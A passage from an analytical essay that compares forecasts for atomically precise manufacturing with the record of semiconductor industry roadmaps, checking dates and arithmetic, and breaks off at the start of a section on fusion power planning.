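Lewis reports that in 1994 Drexler gave two timelines for nanotechnology and called both conservative. He advised anyone counting on its benefits to plan on 20 years, and anyone worried that a competitor would get it first to plan on 10. The two numbers make sense as advice, because someone waiting for a cure should assume it will come late, while someone guarding against a weapon should assume it will come early. Neither is a best guess, and people who repeat one without its purpose turn it into a forecast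 that Drexler didn't make.

A decade later the estimates were much the same. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) thought it plausible that designing an assembler and building early prototypes would take one to two decades. They added that most estimates ranged from one to four decades and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected it to take longer. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on exponential trends, predicted that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025. In 2013 the science historian James Burke imagined people receiving kits for home "nano-fabricators" from 2040, with everyone owning one by 2042. After reviewing these dates, Lewis wondered whether APM always appears to be about 20 years in the future.

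Drexler read his 2015 date off a curve, and Freitas and Merkle estimated the length of a job. In both cases, the time remaining should shrink each year. Repeating the same number every year is therefore harder to defend here than when forecasters are waiting for a single insight and can honestly do so. If a twenty-year job still needs twenty years after two decades, either hardly anyone has been doing it or the original estimate left out most of the work.

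### Merkle's "How long?"

In *How long?*, a short essay that a blog reposted in 2008, Ralph Merkle considers when we will develop molecular manufacturing. Merkle, a computer scientist who helped invent public-key cryptography, writes that the scientifically correct answer is "I don't know", but he still estimates a date from the trend in computer hardware. Logic devices became steadily smaller and cheaper as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that if this trend is to continue, we will have to develop molecular manufacturing between 2010 and 2020.

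Merkle's curve gives the years in which chipmakers would need molecular manufacturing, assuming that nothing else could keep computers improving. It gives no reason to think that anyone could supply it by then. Chipmakers turned out not to need it, because they kept improving their products through 2020 with better lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute argued similarly in 2007 that keeping up with Moore's law would require a wider range of atomically precise products, probably within 15 years.

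Merkle then undermines his own date. He writes that no law of nature keeps people from meeting the schedule, beating it or falling behind it. He considers it much worse that a trend makes the schedule seem ordained, as if nanotechnology would arrive whatever anyone did. He thinks the time needed depends heavily on effort, and that people will get there sooner if they pursue the goal systematically and much later if they wait for someone to stumble on it. He compares the task to the Moon landing and the Manhattan Project, and doubts that a scientist would produce something like a Space Shuttle by accident. He concludes that a lot depends on when the work starts.

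He is right that effort matters, but this leaves very little of the date. If the schedule depends on what people do, 2010 to 2020 is a target, and the actual forecast is a conditional one:

arrival = year serious work starts + time the work takes

The essay gives neither quantity. The one to two decades that Merkle and Freitas thought plausible in 2004 could supply the second, but nobody could test the forecast until serious work started, and its defenders could blame any delay on work not having started. With a list of milestones, observers could at least check how much progress each year of partial effort had made.

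The joke about the Bunsen burner also assumes that the remaining work is laborious but routine, which critics dispute. The Manhattan Project grew large only after physicists had discovered fission and counted the neutrons it released. President Kennedy set the Moon as a goal after rockets had put people into space. No comparable experiment had shown that an assembler would work.

### A clear view of a distant place

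Robin Hanson, an economist who admires Drexler's engineering, made the most direct objection to the short dates. In *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), he accepts that physical law allows manufacturing far better than today's, but argues that this is little evidence of how soon people will acquire it. Drexler's calculations would be just as correct if technology took another few centuries to reach the limits he described at its present rate of progress, or millennia at a tenth of that rate.

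Hanson also found no argument in Drexler's work for expecting the technology to appear suddenly, except that people who had it could do many things quickly. He compares this with jets, which can circle the world in a day or so. Their speed didn't mean that the first nation to industrialize could take over the world.

Freitas and Merkle, who were far more optimistic, accepted part of this point in 2004. They warned that a climber should not confuse a glimpse of the summit with being close to it. They proposed working backwards, and quoted Drexler's 1992 description of "backward chaining", in which a planner starts from the goal, looks for situations one step short of it, and repeats this until reaching something a laboratory can do now. Merkle likened the intermediate technologies to base camps on a mountain. A planner can't choose the camps without knowing where the summit is, so Freitas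 and Merkle wanted somebody to produce a detailed assembler design first, even if nobody could build it yet.

Hanson offered his own estimate by a much simpler method. He guessed that the field had come about 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. Simple proportion gives somewhat less:

if 30% took 27 years, the other 70% takes 27 × 70 ÷ 30 = 63 years

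if 10% took 27 years, the other 90% takes 27 × 90 ÷ 10 = 243 years

The method includes all the delays that planners tend to forget. Its weakness is that nobody can measure what percentage of an unknown route is complete, and Hanson said he would love to hear more expert estimates. One commenter accepted his estimate of centuries if human minds did the work, but thought machine intelligence could reasonably be expected to speed it up.

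### The 2006 review

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a way of manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, reports the result. The council's committee also decided to consider Drexler's larger proposal.

On self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and stick where they fit, the committee was positive. Companies already used it to make materials and simple devices. But it has no way to correct mistakes, so the yield falls as the number of parts grows. Suppose that each joining fails once in ten thousand times:

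1,000 parts: 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90% of products are correct

100,000 parts: 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.005% of products are correct

This is one reason to want machines that position parts and check them. The committee found such machines difficult to assess because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It didn't call them impossible, and it compared Drexler's analysis to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space rockets. However, a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. In the committee's words, the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

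The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach, or the best research paths to the most capable ones. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theoretical models. These findings undermine any date based on the models alone. Planners can't estimate how long the research will take if they don't know which path to follow, and they can't be sure it will lead to a useful factory if they don't know the achievable error rate.

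The same chapter contains a date of its own, though a narrow one. In 2006 the newest chip factories made wires as thin as 90 nanometres. If the smallest dimension in mass production kept halving about every five years, the committee calculated, industry would be using lithography at the scale of atoms in about 40 years. The arithmetic is easy to check:

40 years ÷ 5 years = 8 halvings

90 nanometres ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.35 nanometres

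That is roughly the distance between neighbouring atoms on a silicon surface, and it gives a date of about 2046. The date depends heavily on the rate. A halving every three years would give 2030, and one every seven years would give 2062. Drexler's date of 2015 and Merkle's range of 2010 to 2020 also came from trends in miniaturization, so extending similar trends gave dates about three decades apart.

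The 40-year figure supports the modest claim that patterning silicon atom by atom on an industrial scale wouldn't require a break with past progress. Researchers had already done it slowly in laboratories, so the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier. But the National Research Council warned that silicon transistors stop working as they approach atomic size. Chipmakers might have no reason to pay for further shrinking unless someone invented a new device that needed it. The figure is also not a timeline for molecular manufacturing, because even a factory that could draw atomic patterns on silicon could not build arbitrary solid objects from small molecules.

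### The 2007 roadmap

While the committee was working, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a large American research organisation, were trying to produce the missing plan. Foresight's *Roadmap Background* records an initial grant of $250,000 in June 2005 from the family foundation of Ted Waitt, founder of the computer company Gateway. The organisers held four workshops between October 2005 and December 2006, three of them hosted by US national laboratories. Drexler was one of three technical leaders, and the steering committee included prominent chemists such as Fraser Stoddart and Paul Alivisatos.

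Their roadmap has two starting points. One is the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can move or remove single atoms. In the Foresight Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group*, John Randall of the company Zyvex Labs describes a way to build with it. An operator covers a flat silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen atoms, which stops other atoms from sticking, and uses current from the tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The operator then lets in a gas containing silicon and hydrogen. The silicon attaches only at the bare spots, and the hydrogen covers it, so growth stops after one layer. Repeating the process with new patterns builds up a solid shape.

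Randall divided this route into seven phases:

1. One tip builds small silicon structures.
2. The process uses two materials, such as silicon and germanium, and needs less patterning for each layer.
3. Up to about 1,000 tips work in parallel.
4. Up to about a million tips work in parallel, and manufacturers stamp copies of what they make.
5. Atomically precise templates replace the tips, and the process adds metals and insulators.
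6. Tiny positioning machines come together from atomically precise parts.
7. Those machines build more machines like themselves.

He also named products that could pay for the work along the way. The first was a silicon wall a known number of atoms wide, which chipmakers could use as a measuring standard. He thought it would cost well under $1,000 to make and could sell for several thousand. He gave no dates for the phases.

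The other starting point is biology. DNA strands can fold into frameworks with hundreds or thousands of distinct sites. Engineered proteins would attach to those sites and hold other components, such as metal particles or nanotubes, in place. Researchers would then try to build artificial ribosomes that work with tougher materials than amino acids, and use what those ribosomes produce to make better machines. The planners expected the two routes to merge eventually.

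Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute gave ranges of years for each level of ability, counted from 2007:

| Level | What people could make | Years from 2007 | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | Layered crystals made by arrays of tips; self-assembled frameworks of about 10 million atoms | 2–10 | 2009–2017 |
| Level 1 | Products of about 100 million atoms, made with artificial machines that build polymers | 5–15 | 2012–2022 |
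| Level 2 | Tough systems of about a billion atoms in many engineering materials | 10–25 | 2017–2032 |
| Level 3 | Systems as complex as ordinary manufactured goods of 2007 | 15–30 | 2022–2037 |
| Level 3+ | Large arrays of complex systems, about a kilogram at a time | 15–30 or more | 2022–2037 or later |

The roadmap gives no probabilities for the ranges and no calculation behind them. Its editors warn against relying on them, writing that the specifics of the later lines of advance are speculative and that the lack of concrete designs limits what anyone can conclude about development times and costs. The table shows only question marks for the quantities that arrays of tips would produce. A separate chart sorts the applications into three "horizons" without giving any years.

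Many of the research goals have no clear end point. Improving the methods for depositing single atomic layers, for example, could continue forever. Some goals are specific enough to serve as milestones, such as a positioning system accurate to better than 0.1 nanometres in at least three directions. Some steps also depended on unsolved problems. Randall describes a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Calculations indicated that it would be stable and work, but nobody had made one or worked out how to reload it after each use.

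The planners compared their roadmap with the semiconductor industry's and admitted that they couldn't hope to match it. Chip companies use theirs to make sure that all the equipment for the next generation of an existing product is ready at the same time. Nanotechnology had no product yet, and the people who would have to cooperate came from many fields and had not agreed on a design. The nanotechnology roadmap is therefore mostly an argument for funding research, with an informed guess about the order of events. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute fairly described it as a first attempt and a call to action.

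### Hall and the case for many routes

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who contributed to the roadmap and later led Foresight, thinks the exact pathway matters little and the date depends on determination. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*, he claims that nanotechnology could bring unfathomably high living standards in a decade or two "with the proper urgency".

Hall himself has backed quite different routes. His paper for the roadmap proposes a molecular version of a 3D printer, which would place building blocks between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Blocks of that size could align themselves once they were close enough, so the printer wouldn't need atomic accuracy. He has also promoted a method that Feynman described in 1959. An operator uses mechanical hands to build a set a quarter the size, uses those to build a set a sixteenth the size, and so on. Ten rounds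 would shrink the hands by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech* calls this the roadmap's missing chapter and notes that nobody had made a coordinated attempt at it or even seriously studied whether it could work.

Hall's view has some merit, because only one of the routes has to work, so a forecaster who times a single route will tend to predict too late a date. But this argument holds only if the routes can fail independently. Most of them eventually need a way to pick up a small molecule, bond it in the right place and let go, billions of times with hardly an error. If that step is the hard one, having several routes to it helps much less. And a forecast of "a decade or two" is unjustified for a route whose feasibility nobody has studied, however urgently people pursue it.

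### What people have built

The early biological steps have gone fairly well. In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich reported DNA structures heavier than a billion hydrogen atoms. They contained roughly 100 million atoms, which was more than the roadmap's forecast for its next generation, and they came within its range of dates. But they were almost entirely DNA, and the roadmap's goals also included frameworks that held a wide variety of other parts.

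Protein design has improved even more. The planners had described it as a search through an enormous number of sequences and asked for better software. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made it possible to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to AlphaFold's developers and to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

Building with microscope tips has advanced more slowly. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used the hydrogen method to make a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. This experiment was closer to the first of Randall's phases than to the later ones. Snodin judged in 2022 that the ability to move atoms with these microscopes had not improved much since IBM first demonstrated it in 1989.

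Results at Level 1 are far behind the roadmap. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order, a little like a ribosome. Joining them took more than a day, while a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten amino acids a second. Level 1 required about a gram of product in each laboratory run, and the roadmap's range for reaching it ended in 2022. According to Snodin, nobody had yet used protein structures to position and assemble parts, perhaps the first step on the biological route. The ranges for Levels 2 and 3, which were supposed to follow Level 1, remain open until 2032 and 2037.

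Lack of money explains a good deal of the delay. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute wanted thousands of projects at $1 million each and hundreds at $10 million, followed by tens at $100 million. Even on the lowest reading of those numbers, the total is about $6 billion. Snodin guessed in 2022 that projects fairly well directed at advanced nanotechnology received between $10 million and $100 million a year. At that rate, they would have received between $150 million and $1.5 billion in the 15 years after the roadmap. He thought that the first steps would have few commercial uses, which gives companies little reason to pay for them, and that most researchers in relevant fields hadn't heard of APM.

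Some of the money may also have gone to the wrong steps. Snodin believed that most of the directed funding went to work with scanning microscopes at Zyvex and at the company Canadian Bank Note. He didn't consider this the most promising approach. The roadmap couldn't have prevented this, because it recommended both routes and didn't rank them.

A lack of ideas is harder to show, but protein design is an example. Biologists worked on predicting protein shapes for decades, with plenty of funding for medical reasons, but progress was gradual until researchers applied a new kind of machine learning. A planner in 2007 could see that better design software was needed, but could not have known when it would come or that it would come from AI. The tool for placing carbon atoms may also need a new idea, or it may need only a few hundred million dollars of patient work. Nobody has spent the money,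 so nobody can tell. The slow progress since 2007 is therefore good evidence against dates that assumed the work would happen on its own, but weaker evidence about how long a determined programme would take.

### Recent estimates

Snodin's estimate is the most careful of the recent ones, and he presents it as very rough. He gave advanced nanotechnology a 4 to 5% chance of arriving by 2040. His category is somewhat wider than APM and includes other nanoscale technologies that could manufacture at least as well. He reached the number by adding two cases. In the first, advanced nanotechnology arrives without any help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He put this at 1 to 2%. In the second, transformative AI comes first and speeds up the work:

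16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (it follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

Most of the total therefore comes from a forecast about AI. Snodin wrote in May 2022, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner than they did then. Replacing the 16% with 60% would raise the second case alone to 12%, even if nothing had changed in nanotechnology laboratories.

His median date for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is possible at all, was about 2110, a number he called "very made up". He thought the field had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that rate the rest would take another 315 years, so a median 88 years away requires the work to go several times faster.

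One could object that even 1 to 2% without AI is too high, because no active programme is working towards the technology. The roadmap's shortest time to Level 3 was 15 years, starting from scratch. A new programme that began today and matched it would finish in late 2041, after Snodin's deadline. The early work on DNA and proteins might save a few years, but to meet the deadline the programme would still have to begin almost at once and go about as well as the most optimistic planners hoped. Snodin would probably accept much of this. He expected a long, visible period of development, with companies and universities openly working on the problem, and saw nothing like that when he wrote. He kept the estimate above zero partly because so few people had tried. That left little evidence about what a focused effort could do, so he thought progress might be much faster than expected.

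80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites Snodin's figure, calls the timing "really hard to say", and adds that automating scientific research might shorten the wait significantly. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, discusses how much time this would save. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult these technologies are to build.

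The essay proposes that a researcher define one technology precisely, state assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimate how long they would need to develop it. The workers don't have to be superhuman, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then smarter ones surely could too. The essay gives no estimate for nanotechnology. It reports only one public example of the method, a study of solar power by Damon Binder, who calculated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its energy system in weeks.

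An invented calculation shows why an estimate would be difficult. Suppose that 90 years of work remain at the present pace, half of it thinking and computing and half of it making and testing things in laboratories. AI workers do the first half a hundred times faster and the second half three times faster:

45 ÷ 100 + 45 ÷ 3 ≈ 15.5 years

Even if the thinking took no time, the total would fall by less than six months, whereas making the laboratory work thirty times faster would cut it to about two years. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how far AI could speed up experiments, for example by running thousands of microscopes at once or by replacing most tests with simulations. Estimating that would require working out which experiments are left and which of them must wait for the results of others.

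## The semiconductor industry's roadmap

The nanotechnology planners of 2007 took the semiconductor industry's famous roadmap as their model, but admitted they couldn't match it. Starting in 1992, chipmakers published tables of what their factories would have to achieve over the next 15 years, including many things nobody yet knew how to do. Anyone can check most of these forecasts, because they concern measurable features of products on sale.

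### Dates first, steps second

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires that connect them. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin disc called a wafer, so shrinking the parts gives them more transistors for roughly the same money. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a Scientific American interview, he recalls revising the prediction in 1975 to a doubling every two years.

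American chipmakers began planning together after losing badly to Japan. Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, reports that Japanese companies made 92% of the memory chips sold in the United States in 1985. Two years later, the US government and 14 companies formed a research consortium, SEMATECH. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) credits SEMATECH with the industry's first roadmaps. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, coordinated a national roadmap in 1992 and revised it in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take part, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with a new edition every two years.

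ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2001 Edition, Executive Summary* (2001) explains how 839 volunteer experts, about half of them from chipmakers, produced that edition. A committee set a few headline rows in the roadmap's tables by extending the historical trend. For the later years, this meant a new generation every three years, with dimensions 0.7 times those of the last, so each circuit would take up about half the area (0.7² ≈ 0.5). Working groups then determined what lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments each generation would need.

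The semiconductor industry's planners started with a date and looked for steps that would meet it, whereas most roadmaps add up the steps to arrive at a date. The planners described the roadmap's tables as a challenge to find out what the industry had to develop to stay on Moore's law. The committee also intended its headline targets to offset the working groups' caution.

The planners coloured each cell to show how much they knew. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. They called a year with many red cells a "red brick wall". In 2001, most of the red began within five years.

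The planners acknowledged that red marked both values they expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late, and values they expected it never to reach, so a reader couldn't tell which were which. They warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

### Scoring the 2001 edition

The 2001 edition ran to 2016, so all its dates have passed.

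| Forecast in the 2001 edition | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch of 18 nanometres (2001 pace, extended) | late 2017 | 2018 | under 1 year |
| New insulating material in transistors | about 2005 | 2007 | 2 years late |
| Transistors with a new structure | about 2007 | 2011 | 4 years late |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography in production | 2007–2010 | 2019 | 9–12 years late |
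| Gate length of 18 nanometres | 2010 | 2020 | 10 years late |
| Clock speed of 5.6 gigahertz | 2006 | 2022 | 16 years late |
| Wafers 450 millimetres across | 2013 | not by December 2026 | at least 13 years late |

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a chip's densest pattern. In 2001, the industry's planners expected it to reach 45 nanometres in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016. JEITA's *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成21年度報告* (2009), a Japanese industry report, shows that the dates for 45 and 32 nanometres had not changed. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, 2020 Edition, Lithography* (2020) gives 18 nanometres for 2018, almost exactly on the trend projected in 2001.

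The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and a shorter gate lets the transistor switch faster. The 2001 roadmap listed a gate length of 9 nanometres for 2016. IEEE's roadmap lists 18 nanometres for 2020, ten years later than the 2001 roadmap did, and IEEE expected gates to stop shrinking at 12 nanometres.

Earlier editions made the opposite mistake about gates. Levinson's *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002) said that gates were already nine years ahead of the 1994 roadmap. Manufacturers had started trimming gates after printing them, and Semiconductor Digest reported that the planners moved the target for 25-nanometre gates from about 2013 to 2007. The planners seem to have treated a burst of progress as a lasting trend. Even so, the National Research Council's *Implications of Emerging Micro- and Nanotechnologies* (2002) called past roadmaps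 reliable predictors of chip performance.

The same review reproduces the 2001 forecasts for clock speed, roughly the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. They rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 28.8 in 2016. Desktop processors sold in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz. Slides by Kahng (2002) list the yearly figures, including 5.6 gigahertz for 2006. Desktop processors first exceeded that speed in 2022, and then only in short bursts.

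### Why the half-pitch held

In lithography, a machine projects a pattern onto a wafer's light-sensitive coating. The finest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is approximately:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25, and even 0.3 is difficult to reach.

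In 2001 the best light under development for production had a wavelength of 157 nanometres, which could print features of about 51 nanometres with a very good lens (0.3 × 157 ÷ 0.93). The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2001 Edition, Lithography* (2001) therefore concluded that optical methods could not reach 45 nanometres. Its options for that generation included electron beams, ion beams, X-rays, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Levinson, who chaired the American lithography group, agreed that "without some invention" that changed optical lithography, the industry would need one of the new technologies.

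Chipmakers reached 45 nanometres with none of the listed options. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which allowed a higher numerical aperture:

193-nanometre light in air: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 62 nanometres

193-nanometre light in water: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

Microscopists had long used liquids in this way. The technique was missing from the 2001 chart, but the 2003 edition included it, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future?* (2004). Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* later reported that the industry had crossed the 45-nanometre threshold "without fanfare". To go smaller, manufacturers printed a pattern in several passes, fitting new lines between the old ones.

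EUV took much longer. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines need a vacuum and mirrors. For years the light sources were also too weak to expose wafers quickly enough. Any working method could fulfil the half-pitch forecast, whereas the EUV forecast depended on one machine that was hard to build. Smaller patterns also made each transistor cheaper, so manufacturers had a strong reason to pay for awkward substitutes for EUV.

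No substitute rescued the clock-speed forecast, because the obstacle was heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers make each dimension of a transistor 0.7 times as large, lower the voltage by the same factor and raise the frequency by 1/0.7. Capacitance falls by a factor of 0.7 too, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.49 times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times the area, so the chip gets no hotter. By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current when they are off. With the voltage fixed, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. To limit the heat, companies kept clock speeds nearly level and put several processors on each chip.

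The half-pitch row is an awkward case for Armstrong and Sotala's rule that a forecast deserves weight only if its author can show that no new insight is needed. In 2001 the industry needed an idea that wasn't on its list, but it still met the forecast date. The best explanation is that the trend already reflected decades of earlier ideas, which had arrived about as often as the industry needed them. A forecaster could reasonably expect another one without knowing what it would be. But the clock-speed trend also reflected decades of ideas, and nothing in it indicated that the voltage would stop falling.

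### Forecast or instruction

Perhaps the half-pitch forecasts came true because the industry organised itself to meet them. In his Scientific American interview, Moore calls his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies work to stay on the curve knowing they must do so to remain competitive. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes the physicist Carver Mead, who thought the law was really about people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it.

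The roadmap could also help suppliers coordinate their work. The lenses, coatings, masks and inspection tools for a new generation of chips are useless without one another. A supplier that believes the published date can start work years ahead, confident that the rest will be ready. The lithography planners wanted exposure tools available a year before production, and a version for development work two or three years before production. Flamm writes in *Measuring Moore's Law* that innovation in chipmaking was coordinated and synchronised across different engineering fields.

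Gargini gives the roadmap even more credit. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do when the insulating layer in transistors became too thin to stop current leaking through, but nobody would act. In Gargini's account, the international roadmap mobilised the resources to replace it, and the new material went into production in 2007. He also says that SEMATECH refused to build prototypes of the solutions, and that imec, a Belgian research centre, showed that they worked. Gargini chairs the successor roadmap and once directed technology strategy at Intel, so he is not a neutral source.

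The main evidence on the other side is that Moore's law held for 27 years before the first national roadmap. According to Bits&Chips, Walden Rhines, a former chip-software executive, thinks Moore's law is an ordinary learning curve, in which companies get more efficient as they gain experience. On such a curve, cost typically falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that total doubles at regular intervals, cost falls steadily over time, whether or not anyone believes a prediction that it will.

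Progress sped up after the roadmap began, but the timing doesn't settle whether the roadmap was the cause. New generations came about every three years until the 1990s and then closer to every two. By 2001 the industry was a year ahead of the 1999 edition's date for 130 nanometres. Companies may have treated the published schedule as something to beat. But Gargini traces Intel's acceleration to a decision in 1989, three years before the first national roadmap.

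The clock-speed forecast failed even though the same committee published it for the same companies as the half-pitch forecast, so shared belief and coordination couldn't have been enough. Larger wafers promised cheaper chips, but they failed because the companies that would have had to pay for a complete set of new equipment were unwilling. The roadmap probably made some advances happen a few years earlier where they were physically possible and somebody would profit from them. Nobody can measure how many years earlier, since there was no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare against.

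### The roadmaps that followed

The last international edition of the roadmap was dated 2015 and came out in 2016. By then far fewer companies needed coordinating. Gargini puts the cost of a fully equipped factory at $600–800 million in the 1990s and over $2–3 billion by about 2003. Many companies kept designing chips but paid specialist manufacturers to make them. By 2016 only four companies were making the most advanced processors, and they could plan directly with their suppliers. Chip dimensions had also stopped shrinking together, so suppliers could no longer tell what to build from a single headline number.

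IEEE, a professional association of engineers, took over in 2016 with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which focuses more on complete computing systems. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that one of its first papers predicted an end to traditional shrinking by about 2024. The 2020 edition moved that date to 2028, at a half-pitch of 8 nanometres. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) still covers the next 15 years. The newest version on IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page is a 2025 update.

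The semiconductor industry's planners still set dates for advances they can't yet make. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, Lithography* (2023) projects that stacked devices will require about ten times fewer EUV defects per exposure with each generation, or about a thousand times fewer over three generations. This is many times faster than the current rate of improvement.

imec publishes the other prominent roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists a generation called A14 in 2028, A10 in 2030–31, A7 in 2033 and A3 by 2038. A14 nominally stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres, but its gates would be 45 nanometres apart. That distance would fall to 42 nanometres with A10 and then stay there until after 2035. From A7, manufacturers may stack the two kinds of transistor on top of each other instead of placing them side by side.

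These dates are already slipping. The 2025 version, described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until*, had A14 in 2027 and A7 in 2031, so one revision delayed A14 by a year and A7 by two. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* notes that imec's years don't refer to production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans to start volume production of its own A14 chips in late 2028.

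Tom's Hardware concludes that Moore's law is still alive, but imec's dimensions imply a much slower version. The footprint of a basic logic cell is roughly its height times the distance between gates:

current generation: 132 × 48 ≈ 6,340 square nanometres

A3, in 2038: 50 × 39 = 1,950 square nanometres

About 3.2 times as many cells would fit in the same area after 12 years, a doubling roughly every seven years. Stacking whole chips could add more, but doubling every two years would give 64 times as many over the same period.

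### Without an earlier generation

Chipmakers fund the next generation of chips by selling the current one. The Foresight Institute noted that nanotechnology lacks this advantage. Gargini recalls Andy Grove, who ran Intel, comparing the business to a gambler who puts all his winnings on the next bet. The developers of a first nanofactory have no revenue from an earlier generation, so they depend on governments, donors or companies that want something else from the research.

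Chipmakers can also sell a partial success. If a company aims for 32 nanometres and reaches only 35, it still has a better product than last year's, and its suppliers still get paid. Half of a molecular assembler may have no buyers, so a delay can drive away the money needed to finish the work and make the next target date even less reliable than the last.

Assemblers also have no trend to extend. The chip committee could set a half-pitch for 2016 because it had decades of half-pitches from working factories, but there are no past error rates for assemblers from which to project future ones.

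## Fusion power and its slipping schedules

Fusion power also has no earlier generation of products to sell. Unlike nanotechnology, though, it had an official plan. The US government published it in 1976, with a budget for every year and 1998 as the main date for the first demonstration plant. As of December 2026, nobody has built the plant. Fusion researchers often reply that Congress never provided the money, so nobody tested the date.

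In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Fusion powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs, so physicists have long known that it is possible. The easiest fuel is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and it must not touch the reactor walls. Most researchers confine it with magnetic fields, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others use inertial confinement, in which they crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

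The usual measure of progress is the energy gain, Q:

Q = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to heat the fuel

Breakeven is a Q of 1. A power plant needs a much higher Q because it loses energy running the heating equipment and turning heat into electricity. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a history written for US legislators, puts the requirement above 10.

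### Five budgets, five dates

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran American fusion research in the mid-1970s. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives five funding levels, which the planners called Logics, and a date for each.

| Logic | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | Not given |
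| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logics II to IV cost nearly the same in total because a slower programme needs most of the same machines and has to pay its laboratories for more years. Congress could therefore spend less each year by going slowly, but it wouldn't save much overall.

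The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor would start in 1981 and burn deuterium and tritium. A larger test reactor would follow in 1985, then an experimental plant in 1991 that made net electricity, and then the demonstration plant. The planners also worked backwards from the finished plant to 21 areas where they needed progress, four in physics and the rest in engineering. For each area they scheduled four increasingly demanding tests. This was a much fuller roadmap than the nanotechnology planners produced in 2007.

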